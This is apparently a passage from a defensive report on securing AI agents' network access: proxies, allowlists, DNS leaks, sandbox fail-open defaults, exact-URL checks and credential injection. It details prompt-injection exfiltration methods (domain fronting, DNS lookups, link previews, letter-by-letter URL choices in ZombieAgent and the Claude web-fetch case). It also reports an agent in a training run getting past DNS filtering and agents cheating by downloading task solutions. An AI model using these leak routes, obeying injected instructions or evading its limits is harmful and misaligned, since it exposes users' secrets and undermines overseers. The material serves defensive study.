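Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't terminate TLS, so it has to rely on the host name the client gives it. In its guide to securing agents, Anthropic calls the resulting risk domain fronting, in which the client puts an allowlisted name where the proxy can read it and a different name inside the encrypted request.

The visible name, which this design relies on, often doesn't determine who receives the request. Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), a set of shared servers that answer for large numbers of unrelated sites. A shared server may choose the site by the name in the request's headers, which it reads after decryption. Suppose one CDN serves both `packages.example` and an attacker's site, and the encrypted headers name the attacker's site. The proxy finds a listed name, a public address and a matching name in the TLS handshake,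 so it forwards the connection, and the CDN sends the request to the attacker's site.

The attacker needs a site on the same CDN as a listed host, and the CDN must accept requests whose outer and inner names differ. A CDN operator can refuse such requests, so the risk varies between listed hosts.

A proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can't detect domain fronting. Docker's early documentation calls this problem "inherent to HTTPS proxying", but Docker's own proxy terminates TLS by default and can therefore read the inner name. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and reject the proxy's, so Docker offers a bypass mode for them. In this mode the proxy forwards the traffic unread, and Docker acknowledges that it can't detect domain fronting. A defender should therefore keep the bypass list as short as possible.

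Decrypting a request lets the proxy compare the host name inside it with the name it approved, but the proxy also needs a rule that refuses the request if the two differ. Without TLS termination, the log shows an ordinary connection to `packages.example`. The only visible sign of a mismatch may be an unusual amount of data going out to a host from which the agent normally just downloads.

### Name lookups that stay open

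An environment that blocks every connection can still leak data if it can look up names. The owner of a domain controls the DNS server that answers for all names under it. If an attacker owns `collector.test` and the agent looks up a name under it, the company's own resolver passes the query on until it reaches the attacker's server. The name itself can contain the key, so the agent can send the key out without connecting to the attacker.

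Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised the Sandbox mode of AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents, as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in this mode could still look up public domain names, and showed that an attacker could use these lookups to steal files from a customer's cloud storage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the environment continued to report that network access was disabled, so users would have had to test the sandbox to discover that the lookups still worked.

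BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had rolled it back by November 17. In December it decided to change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode needed lookups to find Amazon's S3 storage service, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network they configure. AWS closed the route on April 15.

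The mode did need some lookups, as AWS said, but only for Amazon's own services. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services", which is more accurate than the original description.

VPC mode had the same gap by default. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) describes running the same test script in each of the service's network modes on April 26. In Sandbox mode, outside names no longer resolved, and only S3 accepted a connection out of the four AWS services he tried. In VPC mode, `google.com` still resolved, although his private network had no route to the internet. Private networks on AWS come with a resolver that looks up any public name and can reach the internet even when the customer's machines can't.

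Gebala then added a DNS firewall, which filters lookups, and allowed only names under `amazonaws.com`. When he ran the script again, `google.com` no longer resolved. Allowing every name under `amazonaws.com` would be far too broad for connections, but it is less dangerous for lookups because Amazon runs the servers that answer them. Gebala showed that the route had been open, but he didn't send a secret through it because he hadn't set up a server to receive data. This is one practitioner's test in one region, but it cost eight cents and others can repeat it.

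AWS's *Network architecture* notes that a DNS firewall can't stop a connection made straight to an IP address, because that involves no lookup. The defender therefore has to restrict both lookups and connections. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and reached an outside chatbot.

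A defender needs logs from outside the proxy to notice this kind of leak, because direct connections and DNS lookups sent to another resolver bypass the proxy. AWS recommends DNS query logs for names and flow logs for IP addresses. Many long, unfamiliar names under a single domain would be the warning sign in a query log.

It's simpler to give the agent no DNS access. Anthropic's guide describes a container without a network interface, where DNS lookups and direct connections both fail, so the proxy has to resolve hostnames.

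### Programs that never contact the proxy

A proxy setting is only a convention, and even harmless software can ignore it. Anthropic says that common tools such as `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git` follow the setting, but the standard `fetch` function in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. If the defender has blocked direct connections, a program that ignores the setting fails and somebody investigates. Otherwise the program works normally but its requests are missing from the proxy's log, which nobody is likely to notice unless they compare that log with a record of all connections.

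One solution is a transparent proxy. The operating system redirects outgoing connections to it, whatever the program's settings. But the client doesn't send a transparent proxy a separate request naming the host, so the proxy has to read the name from the TLS handshake, where Encrypted Client Hello can hide it.

Some commands may also run outside the sandbox by design. Administrators can lock Claude Code's list of allowed hosts but not its list of commands excluded from the sandbox, so developers can always add to the second list. Even a correct, locked allowlist may therefore not apply to every command.

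A sandboxed program might also get a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Programs on one computer often communicate through Unix sockets, which are local connections that don't use the network. In WSL2, which runs Linux on Windows, for instance, a Linux command can start a Windows program through such a socket. The component that blocks these sockets in Claude Code's Linux sandbox is optional, so an administrator should check that each machine has it.

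### An empty list treated as no restriction

In December 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) recorded a flaw in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the open-source version of the software that confines Claude Code's commands. An empty allowlist should block every host, but if the user had configured no allowed domains, the software did not properly enforce the network restrictions. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw.

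The advisory attributes the flaw to a bug in the sandboxing logic. An empty list can mean that the user wants to allow nothing or hasn't set a rule yet, and programmers can easily confuse the two. Docker's older accounts, described earlier, allow everything by design when the list is empty, which poses the same danger to a user who expects isolation.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10. That seems too low for anyone who left the allowlist empty to keep an agent offline, since the flaw could remove that protection.

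This kind of fault is hard to notice because nothing stops working. Developers usually test a list by checking that a listed host is reachable and an unlisted one is blocked. That test would have missed this flaw, which affected only empty lists, so finding it required trying to connect with the list empty.

Other companies' products also use this runtime, so a flaw in it can affect them too. GitLab uses it to confine the agents that work on its customers' projects. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* requires custom images to have version 0.0.20 or later, which includes the fix. Customers also can't remove a few of GitLab's own hosts from the allowlist, so the list is never empty.

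### A sandbox that fails while the job runs on

A security control fails open if a fault in it lets traffic through. GitLab's sandbox fails open by default. If the runtime is missing, or the machine doesn't let it create a sandbox, the agent's job runs without one. GitLab calls this "graceful fallback". The job can then contact anything the machine can reach, and neither the project's allowlist nor the administrator's applies.

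The administrator assumes that the sandbox is running because it has been configured. GitLab prints a warning in the job's log, but nobody has much reason to open the log if the job succeeds. Claude Code has a similar default, which ordinary machines can trigger. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has by default required an administrator to grant permission before the sandbox's Linux component can create the isolated environment it needs.

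Vendors have a reason to choose this default, since customers notice an outage at once, while a missing sandbox may cause no visible trouble for months. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an outage in June 2026, when a configuration change stopped agent jobs from starting in new projects and others that used the default set-up with the sandbox on, because the sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection that the jobs needed. But a company that relies on the allowlist to protect private data should prefer an outage to a missing sandbox.

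GitLab now has a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes such jobs fail. An administrator can turn it on for a whole organisation, and individual projects can't turn it off. The setting checks for the runtime's command inside the job, but a project that supplies its own software image or set-up script controls which program that command runs. GitLab therefore says that the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. An agent that can edit the set-up script could weaken the check on later jobs.

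For jobs that run without a sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting outbound traffic where they run, for example with a firewall on the host machine. This is good advice even with the stricter setting on, because a firewall outside the job keeps working whether or not the sandbox starts, and the project's own files can't change it.

### Requests from somebody else's machine

An egress proxy covers only traffic from the agent's environment, so even a perfect proxy can't inspect a request made by another company's machine.

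Link previews are one way past the check. When somebody posts a link in a chat, services such as Slack and Telegram may fetch the page to show its title and picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how an injected instruction can lead an agent that people use through chat to write a link containing private data in its reply. The chat service then fetches the link without a click. The agent has only sent a message to the chat service, which must be on its allowlist for the agent to reply.

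PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed in this way by default when used with Telegram. Setting `linkPreview: false` in OpenClaw turns the previews off for Telegram. Other agents and chat services need their own settings, and PromptArmor would like chat companies to offer them for individual channels. Where no such setting exists, the program that posts the agent's replies could remove links to unlisted hosts before posting.

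A defender can find out whether previews are on by having the agent post a harmless link that points to a web server the company controls. If the server's log shows a visit before anyone clicks, some machine is fetching the agent's links. PromptArmor runs a public test site for the same purpose. The defender can't tell from the egress proxy's log, which records only the message to the chat service.

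Tools that run on the model provider's machines, such as web search and code execution, also bypass the proxy. This breaks the assumption that all of the agent's tools run inside its sandbox. A developer might turn on code execution to let the agent draw a chart, without realising that the code runs on a machine with different network rules. Houlamy and colleagues' relay blocks such tools by default.

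If the agent needs one of these tools, the defender has to rely on the provider's network settings. AgentCore Code Interpreter is such a tool, and Gebala found that its Public mode let code connect to any host on the internet. He also found that AWS's built-in interpreter was missing from the list of interpreters the service returned, although it appeared on AWS's website. An automated audit could therefore report that a company had no interpreters while its agents were using one. AWS describes the built-in interpreter as having the most restrictive configuration, so the harm may be small, but an auditor should still check the agents' own configuration for tools that run elsewhere.

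### An acceptance test

A defender can test for most enforcement faults in an afternoon, before the agent receives any private data. Reading the configuration isn't enough. Docker says the policy its cloud sandboxes display may not show the full combination of rules that apply, and advises users to attempt a connection from inside the sandbox and then read the decision log.

The tests need a server and a domain that the company controls and has left off the allowlist. The tester should check the logs of the test server and of the DNS server for its domain, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. In BeyondTrust's first test of AgentCore, the connection appeared to fail, but the DNS lookup had already reached the researchers' server.

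The tester should make the requests from a plain script, because a model might refuse or change them, and should start the script in the same way as the agent's own commands. The tester should repeat the first four tests for each tool that can make requests, since different tools may follow different rules. Before starting, the tester should confirm that a request to `packages.example` succeeds, because almost every test would pass if the network connection were broken.

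| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Request the test server by name through the proxy | The proxy refuses and logs the attempt. Neither the request nor a lookup arrives. |
| Connect directly to the test server's IP address | The connection fails, and nothing arrives. |
| Look up a new name under the test domain | The lookup fails, and the domain's DNS server receives no query. The name must be new because a resolver may answer an old one from memory. |
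| Start a child process that ignores the proxy settings and contacts the test server | The connection fails, or a transparent proxy intercepts and refuses it. Nothing arrives. |
| Empty the allowlist, then request the test server and `packages.example` | The proxy refuses both. |
| Stop the proxy, request `packages.example`, then start a new job | The request fails. The new job either refuses to start or has no network access. |

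The defender should repeat the tests after every update to the sandbox, the proxy or the agent, and at regular intervals if another company runs any of them. AWS's first fix for the lookups in Sandbox mode lasted at most 16 days, so a customer who tested only in early November 2025 could have passed the tests and been exposed again before the end of the month.

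## What does an allowlist cost, and what can replace it on the open web?

An allowlist that passes every acceptance test still blocks legitimate hosts that nobody thought to add. This is rarely a problem for the coding agent in the running example, because a developer can name its three hosts in advance. But suppose the company also has a research agent, which compares date libraries by reading whatever blogs, manuals and forum threads it finds by searching. Nobody can write an allowlist for that agent in advance, because finding the hosts is part of its task.

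### The cost for coding agents

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, under three policies. The first had no restrictions. The second took away root (administrator) privileges. The third, the strict policy, also made most of the filesystem read-only, closed the remaining ways to gain privileges, and sent all traffic through a proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains. Each agent tried each task three times under each policy.

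Under the strict policy, each agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. No run used the allowlist alone, so these figures don't measure its separate effect. The averages suggest that it accounted for a small part of the loss in success. On the 82 tasks that can be solved under the strict policy, success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost root privileges, and to 65.1% when all the other restrictions were added. That further drop of 1.8 points is the combined effect of the allowlist and the filesystem and privilege rules. The allowlist might reduce success more if used alone, because some runs that it would have caused to fail may already have failed for lack of root privileges.

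The benchmark's reference solutions give more direct evidence. For 36 of the 89 tasks, the solution needs at least one outside host. Together, these solutions use 30 domains, of which only nine were on the allowlist. The researchers left off the other 21 to avoid tailoring the list to the tasks. Even so, the allowlist alone made only one task impossible, because that task required a file that only Hugging Face serves.

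The other tasks had a workaround, but finding it took effort. In one task, 31 of 36 runs requested a statistics package from its usual source and were refused. The agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an operating-system repository on the allowlist. Such detours cost money even when they succeed. In 100 runs of a compiler-building task, the strict policy left one agent's success rate unchanged at 84% but raised the median cost 2.9 times.

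Most of the losses came from tasks whose reference solution no longer worked. On the 32 tasks for which the researchers had to write a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise. A defender can therefore predict how much a list will disrupt an agent's work by running the project's normal build under it, without an agent, and checking what the proxy refuses.

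The list's breadth also helps explain why it blocked so little. It includes `github.com`, `registry.npmjs.org` and `*.amazonaws.com`, all of which accept content from strangers. In one of the new solutions, the allowlist blocked Hugging Face, so the researchers got a model's files from Amazon's storage service instead. The Amazon wildcard allowed this, but it also allows requests to an attacker's storage. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much their policy hinders agents' work, but did not test how well it protects. A three-line list protects much better, but someone has to write one for each job.

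### How repeated prompts weaken the control

A proxy can ask a person about each unlisted host instead of refusing it. Of the 2,051 strict-policy benchmark runs with complete records, 500 had at least one blocked connection, and those 500 averaged 10.5 each. If every blocked connection had produced a prompt, about a quarter of the runs would have interrupted someone roughly ten times. The real number of prompts would be lower, because an agent has no reason to repeat an approved request.

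The benchmark had no attacker, so a person could have approved every request without harm. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless downloads gets into the habit of saying yes, and will probably do the same when the agent asks to contact `collector.test`. If the product adds approved hosts to the allowlist, one careless approval also allows every later request to that host.

An attacker can exploit user approval by making the agent ask repeatedly. Suppose the user approves one malicious request in 20 without reading it. If each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. If a proxy refuses these requests without asking the user, repeating them doesn't help the attacker.

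A research agent would prompt the user far more often than a coding agent, because nearly every search leads to a site it hasn't visited before. OpenAI doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites when ChatGPT opens links, partly because strict lists cause frequent warnings and false alarms, and people learn to click through them. It gives no figures for how often they do. Its other reason is that a link can start at a trusted site and redirect elsewhere.

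### Checking the exact URL

OpenAI chose to check the whole URL instead of the host. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler visits public web pages and records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, the software looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent fetches it without asking.
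4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning.

Suppose the research agent holds the 20-character access key, and an injected instruction tells it to put the key into a URL at `collector.test`. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't have published that URL for the crawler to find, so the URL fails the check and the request is blocked. This holds however the agent disguises the key, so the check avoids the main weakness of payload scanning. It is still default deny, but a crawler builds the list, which contains individual URLs instead of hosts.

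A redirect gives the attacker little help here. The server that issues it has only what the agent has already sent it, so an indexed URL that forwards to `collector.test` can't add the key to the redirected request.

The warning is also better designed than a prompt that asks whether to allow a host. It shows the URL with a notice that the link may contain information from the conversation, which is what the user needs to judge. The software can also send the agent to another website instead, so some unverified links need no prompt.

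The check also makes agents less usable, because the crawler can't have indexed a page published a minute ago, a document behind a login, or the results of a search that nobody has made before. A coding agent constantly makes such searches when it queries a package registry, so a short host allowlist still suits it better. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the URLs its agents need is in the index.

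OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL it fetches. The check doesn't make the page trustworthy or remove injected instructions from it. The claim doesn't cover text that an agent types into a form, which travels in the request body.

The check protects only the products that use it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger recalls that OpenAI left its first link check, from December 2023, out of the macOS and iOS apps. He expects uneven adoption to remain a risk because some OpenAI developers may not know the newer check exists.

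### What a choice of URL can convey

Even if every URL in the index is public and harmless, the agent can leak data through its choice of which ones to fetch. If an attacker runs a website with 36 indexed pages, injected text can assign one page to each letter and digit. The agent then spells out the key by fetching the page for each character in turn, and the attacker reads it from the server's log. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger had described the method in 2023, and he notes that many larger blogs already have 36 indexed pages.

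A choice among $N$ URLs conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, the same sum that gave 6 bits for a choice among 64 links. The key contains about 103.4 bits, so the number of requests needed is $103.4 / \log_2 N$, rounded up:

| Indexed URLs the attacker can use | Bits per request | Requests needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 104 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 20 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 9 |
| 1,679,616 | 20.68 | 5 |

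Adding pages quickly brings the attacker diminishing returns. Going from 36 pages to 4,096 saves 11 requests, but saving another four takes about 1.7 million pages, all of which the crawler must have recorded. A larger set also makes it harder for the agent to translate the key into the right sequence of addresses. To send the key in one request, the attacker would need a page for each of the $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ possible keys.

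Other private data is much easier to guess than a random key. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker with 10,000 indexed pages could learn it from one visit. With two pages, the attacker could learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from one visit, such as whether the user's company is preparing a takeover. The exact-URL check makes stealing documents slow and stealing keys awkward, but it does little to protect single facts like these.

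The attacker also has to see which pages the agent visits, which normally means running the website. A defender could therefore limit how many pages an agent may fetch from one site during a task. A legitimate research task might need three pages from a little-known blog but would rarely need 20. An attacker could respond by spreading the pages over several domains, which would cost somewhat more.

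### ZombieAgent

Attackers could use this method against an earlier OpenAI rule without getting any pages indexed. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, explains that under this rule ChatGPT opened links exactly as provided and refused to add anything to them, even when told to. This blocked the usual attack of adding private data to an attacker's address.

Radware researcher Zvika Babo sent an email with hidden instructions and a ready-made URL for each character. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the email, looked up private information and opened the URL for each of its characters in turn. ChatGPT never altered a URL, so it complied with the rule. The requests came from OpenAI's own servers, so they bypassed any egress proxy at the user's company.

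Babo reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware says an improved version of the attack worked every time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. According to the news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT may open, and a link can now qualify by appearing in a public index. URLs made up for one email would fail that test, but an attacker could still pass it by preparing a website in advance and waiting for the crawler to index it.

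### Caching and repeat visits

Embrace The Red suggests two further measures. The software could cache each page for a few minutes and use that copy if the agent requests the page again, or it could refuse to visit the same URL twice in one session. While either measure is in force, the attacker's server receives only one request for each URL.

This would weaken the simple version of the attack, with one page per character. A random 20-character key contains 15 or 16 different characters on average, so four or five of the 20 requests would never arrive. The attacker would learn which characters the key contains and the order in which they first appear, but not where the repeats belong. About 22 million keys would match what the attacker learned if the key has 16 different characters, and about 450 million if it has 15. That is a lot to try against a service that limits failed logins, but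 far fewer than the $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ possible keys.

An attacker who expects the measure can get around it by using more pages. If each of the key's 20 positions has its own set of 36 pages, the agent never needs to visit a page twice. The attacker then needs 720 indexed pages instead of 36, but the leak still takes 20 requests. Radware's attack already used separate URLs for each position, because requests can arrive out of order.

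Refusing repeat visits limits how much data a small website can receive. An agent can visit 36 pages once each in $36!$ different orders, so the order can convey $\log_2 36! \approx 138$ bits. That is enough for the example key but far too little for a customer database. However, the limit applies to one session, and Radware had also found a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made later conversations leak data.

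### Fetching only URLs already in the conversation

Anthropic uses a different rule in the web-fetch tool that it offers developers through its API. According to *Web fetch tool*, as it stood in June 2026, Claude can't construct URLs and can fetch only those that have already appeared in the conversation, either in the user's messages or in the results of certain tools, including web searches and earlier fetches. The rule needs no index, and it works for a page published a minute ago if the user pastes in the link.

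Exceptions weaken the rule. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) liked the idea of limiting an agent to URLs from the user's prompts, but was disappointed that URLs in tool results were also allowed. An attacker who controls a fetched page can fill it with links, and the agent is then permitted to fetch any of them.

Ayush Paul demonstrated the consequence on Claude's chat assistant, as Willison (2026) reported in July. Paul's website told Claude it had to identify its user by following links letter by letter. Each page offered a new set of links, and Claude's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen them.

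In a post on a personal blog, dyb counts 27 links on each page, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each fetch leaks $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits. dyb estimates that the whole leak took about 30 fetches, which could carry roughly 143 bits, enough for the example key.

Caching would not have helped, because the server could generate fresh URLs after every choice. OpenAI's index would have made this attack much harder, because the crawler must have recorded a URL before the agent requests it. An attacker can prepare thousands of pages, but not a separate page for every possible sequence of ten letters.

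Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. According to Willison, Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. This closes the route, but it also stops the agent from doing research as people do, by following links from one page to the next. The agent has to find the linked page through a search or ask the user to paste in the address. If an attacker gets several pages into the search results, the agent's choice among them still conveys a few bits.

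| What the agent may fetch without asking | What an attacker needs to leak data through the choice of URL | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Any URL on a listed host | a way to see requests to a listed host | the agent can't read unlisted sites |
| Any URL exactly as provided (ChatGPT before December 2025) | a set of URLs in the injected text | the agent can't fill in a search address |
| URLs in an independent index (OpenAI's current check) | a website with many indexed pages | warnings for new, private and unusual pages |
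| URLs in the conversation, including links in fetched pages (Claude before the fix) | one page full of links | the agent can't construct an address |
| URLs from the user or from search results (Claude after the fix) | several pages in the search results | the agent can't follow links |

A defender can combine these rules with a limit on the number of fetches. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this but no default limit. With a maximum of five fetches, an attacker with 36 pages would receive about 26 bits, or five characters of the key. An attacker with 4,096 pages would receive 60 bits, which still leaves more than ten trillion possible keys. But the limit applies to each API request from a developer's program, so a long conversation may include several sets of five fetches. Five pages may also be too few for serious research.

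Anthropic doesn't treat its rule as sufficient. It advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. If leaks are a concern, it suggests turning the tool off or restricting it to known domains. The company in the running example could follow this advice by giving the research agent an environment with no access key and no source code. The coding agent would keep the key and its three-line allowlist. Injected text might still reach the coding agent in a summary of the research, but a request from that agent to `collector.test` would fail as before.

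This arrangement protects the key, but the research question may also be confidential. An agent investigating a takeover target needs the target's name, and a page it reads can contain instructions designed to extract that name.

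## What should stand beside an allowlist, and when is scanning worth its cost?

The research agent can't leak the access key because the company never gave it the key. The coding agent needs the key, for example to log in to the company's account on `code.example`, but the key doesn't have to be in its environment.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

In credential injection, the proxy adds a secret to an approved request, so the agent never holds it. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker's sandboxes. The real key stays in the password store of the developer's computer, and the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends an HTTPS request to one of the service's domains, the proxy looks up the key, writes it into the authentication header and forwards the request. If injected text makes the agent send "its key" to an attacker,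 the attacker gets only the placeholder, even if the agent encodes or splits what it sends.

Without such an arrangement, keys tend to accumulate on the machines where agents run. Maiti found 12 API keys in the shell start-up file of one of the healthcare company's nine agents. Another agent kept all its keys in a file that any program on the machine could read. In the new design, a separate program beside each agent holds the keys. The agent sends its requests to that program, which adds the key and forwards them to the outside service.

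In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested credential injection in a product made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox, with the expected results written down beforehand, and all 16 passed. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no key. The team found no key in the environment variables or the usual files, or in the replies from three public services that return whatever they receive. The checks covered only two services and left out redirects and hostile destinations.

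One of the two services rejected the request because it expected its key in the URL, and the proxy had been set up to put the key in a header. The key stayed safe, but a developer in a hurry might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the agent's environment.

The test also shows why injection can't replace an allowlist. The sandbox could reach all three public services, so an agent could have sent them any other data it held. That can include private data the agent has to read to do its job, such as source code, customer records and the contents of emails. Varlock, a tool that also injects secrets, doesn't restrict destinations by default either, and according to its documentation this default is not containment.

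The agent can also still use whatever permissions the key carries. Docker's built-in GitHub service adds the user's token to requests for six domains, including `gist.github.com`. If the token allows it, an injected instruction can still make the agent publish source code, and the proxy will authenticate the request. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after credential injection, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the team's own judgments, but the difference makes sense because the agent keeps the key's permissions. The company should give the proxy a key with access to one project rather than the whole account.

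Injection can also block attacks in which the attacker supplies a key, such as the one that uploaded files to the attacker's own account on Anthropic's API. For its built-in services, Docker overwrites the authentication header, so the company's key would replace the attacker's and the file would go to the company's account. This works only if the service doesn't accept a key anywhere else in the request. For custom secrets, Docker's proxy replaces only a placeholder, so it leaves the attacker's key in place. A defender who wants this protection should check whether a product overwrites the header or only replaces a placeholder.

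A secret can also come back to the agent in a reply, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret, it searches the reply for that secret and masks it if it appears in plain text, Base64 or two other common encodings. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service might split the secret across several fields. Varlock advises users to inject a secret only for hosts they trust not to return it.

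Having the proxy inject secrets moves them from many agents, which read text from strangers, to one program that doesn't. This is usually safer, but the proxy then holds all the secrets an attacker wants. Kenney and colleagues note that in 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets it stored for users of its Spaces service, and advised those affected to replace them. The proxy therefore needs to be updated quickly and to have few administrators.

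### Rules on method and path

Once the proxy terminates TLS, it can restrict what the agent does on a listed host. Codex cloud has an optional setting that permits only the HTTP methods GET, HEAD (which fetches only a reply's headers) and OPTIONS (which checks what a server supports). It blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the usual methods for uploading, changing and deleting data.

OpenAI illustrates the risk with a bug report whose text leads the agent to send the project's latest commit message to an outside server in the body of a POST request. Limiting the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests would block that request, but the agent could still send the message in the address of any permitted request. Larger files would take more requests, about 170 for a 1 MB file in Base64 if the server accepts addresses of 8,000 characters. The limit therefore stops ordinary uploads, including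 most accidental ones, but an attacker who controls a server on a listed domain can still receive data.

Restricting requests by method also blocks some harmless work. Git normally uses POST to download a project over HTTPS as well as to upload one, and model APIs receive prompts by POST. The path often distinguishes requests that use the same method. Git, for example, uses one path for fetching and another for uploading. A useful rule therefore combines host, method and path. *Credential proxy*, a documentation page for fnox, another tool that injects secrets, gives an example rule that ties a GitHub token to `api.github.com`, to the methods GET, POST and PATCH, and to paths under `/repos/example/`. In strict mode, fnox refuses requests to hosts without a rule.

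In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) needed rules like these because the agents they were training cheated. The team had removed the solutions from the version history of some programming tasks, but in 24 of 66 sessions in a later audit, agents downloaded the project or its published fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, and the others 0.05. The team couldn't always cut off the network, because setting up a task involves copying repositories and installing software.

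The team extended their egress proxy with an ordered list of allow and deny rules on host, path and method, followed by ready-made rules for common registries and then a default deny. A public server for Go modules can supply later versions of the project that an agent is supposed to repair, so the rules that deny that project and its copies come before the rule that allows the server. In Codex and Docker's current sandboxes, by contrast, a deny rule takes precedence wherever it appears.

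The proxy also has a log-only mode that records what a policy would block but lets everything through. A defender can run a new policy this way for a few days of normal work and add any missing rules. The policy protects nothing during that time, so the trial should use a project without sensitive data.

Zarov and colleagues also use separate policies for setup and for the agent's own work. The environment switches policies before the agent's first command, and the proxy closes every connection opened under the setup policy. Otherwise, a program started during setup could keep using its connection after the switch. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) recommends the same sequence for the company's sandboxes, with dependencies installed before the network is locked down. But installing a package can run code written by strangers, so the setup policy should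 be narrow too, and where possible, private data should arrive only after the switch.

A request's method and path don't always show what it does. Some APIs receive every operation as a POST to the same path and name the operation in the body. The proxy then has to read the body, or a program that can interpret the service's operations has to check the agent's tool calls before they become requests. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls this way. In a test with simulated banking tasks, its policy allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Blocking that one payment lowered the success rate on harmless tasks from 100% to 80%, so the rate must be based on very few tasks. Even so, somebody has to add each new recipient to the list,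 which is also a drawback of host allowlists.

### Limits on rate and volume

An injected instruction can still make the coding agent put source code into searches of `packages.example`, because the agent is allowed to use that path for searches. If the attacker can see those searches, a limit on volume caps how much code gets out.

If an agent makes 500 searches and downloads a day, with about 200 characters of path and query in each, it sends about 100 KB of text. A daily limit of 200 KB would allow twice that, but a project that compresses to 10 MB would take at least 50 days to leak this way. The limit would not stop the 13-byte key from leaking, which is why injection comes first.

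The proxy has to count the bytes in the path, query and headers as well as the body, and keep a separate total for each host, because hosts need very different limits. The agent sends the model API large parts of the project with every step, so a limit strict enough to protect the code would stop the agent from working. For `code.example`, the limit could be a few times the size of a normal day's uploads.

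The period over which a proxy counts outbound data matters as much as the amount it allows. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) kept a running estimate of how much information had leaked over a whole conversation. In a small set of synthetic conversations, this caught attacks that detectors looking at one turn at a time had missed. A proxy that resets its count every minute can similarly miss a leak spread over many minutes, so it should also keep totals for the task and the day.

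Kodathala counts only the calls the gateway allows, so an attacker can't use up the agent's allowance with rejected ones. The proxy should still log refusals separately, because an agent that suddenly makes 50 forbidden requests is either broken or following someone else's instructions.

### Where scanning is worth having

None of these controls inspects the contents of a permitted upload. If the agent adds a configuration file with a database password to the company's own project, the host, method, path and size are all correct, and only a scanner would detect the password. Developers often make this mistake. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, which counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made in 2024. These secrets were not disguised, though many may no longer work and the count depends on GitGuardian's definition of a secret.

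A scanner that searches for exact copies of known secrets suits this job, and it works even better with credential injection. If the agent never holds the real key, the key should never appear in a request from its environment, so a match means the arrangement has failed somewhere. The defender can also add a honeytoken, a fake key that no legitimate program uses, to the scanner's list. Chauhan and Revankar generated realistic honeytokens from models of how real keys are built.

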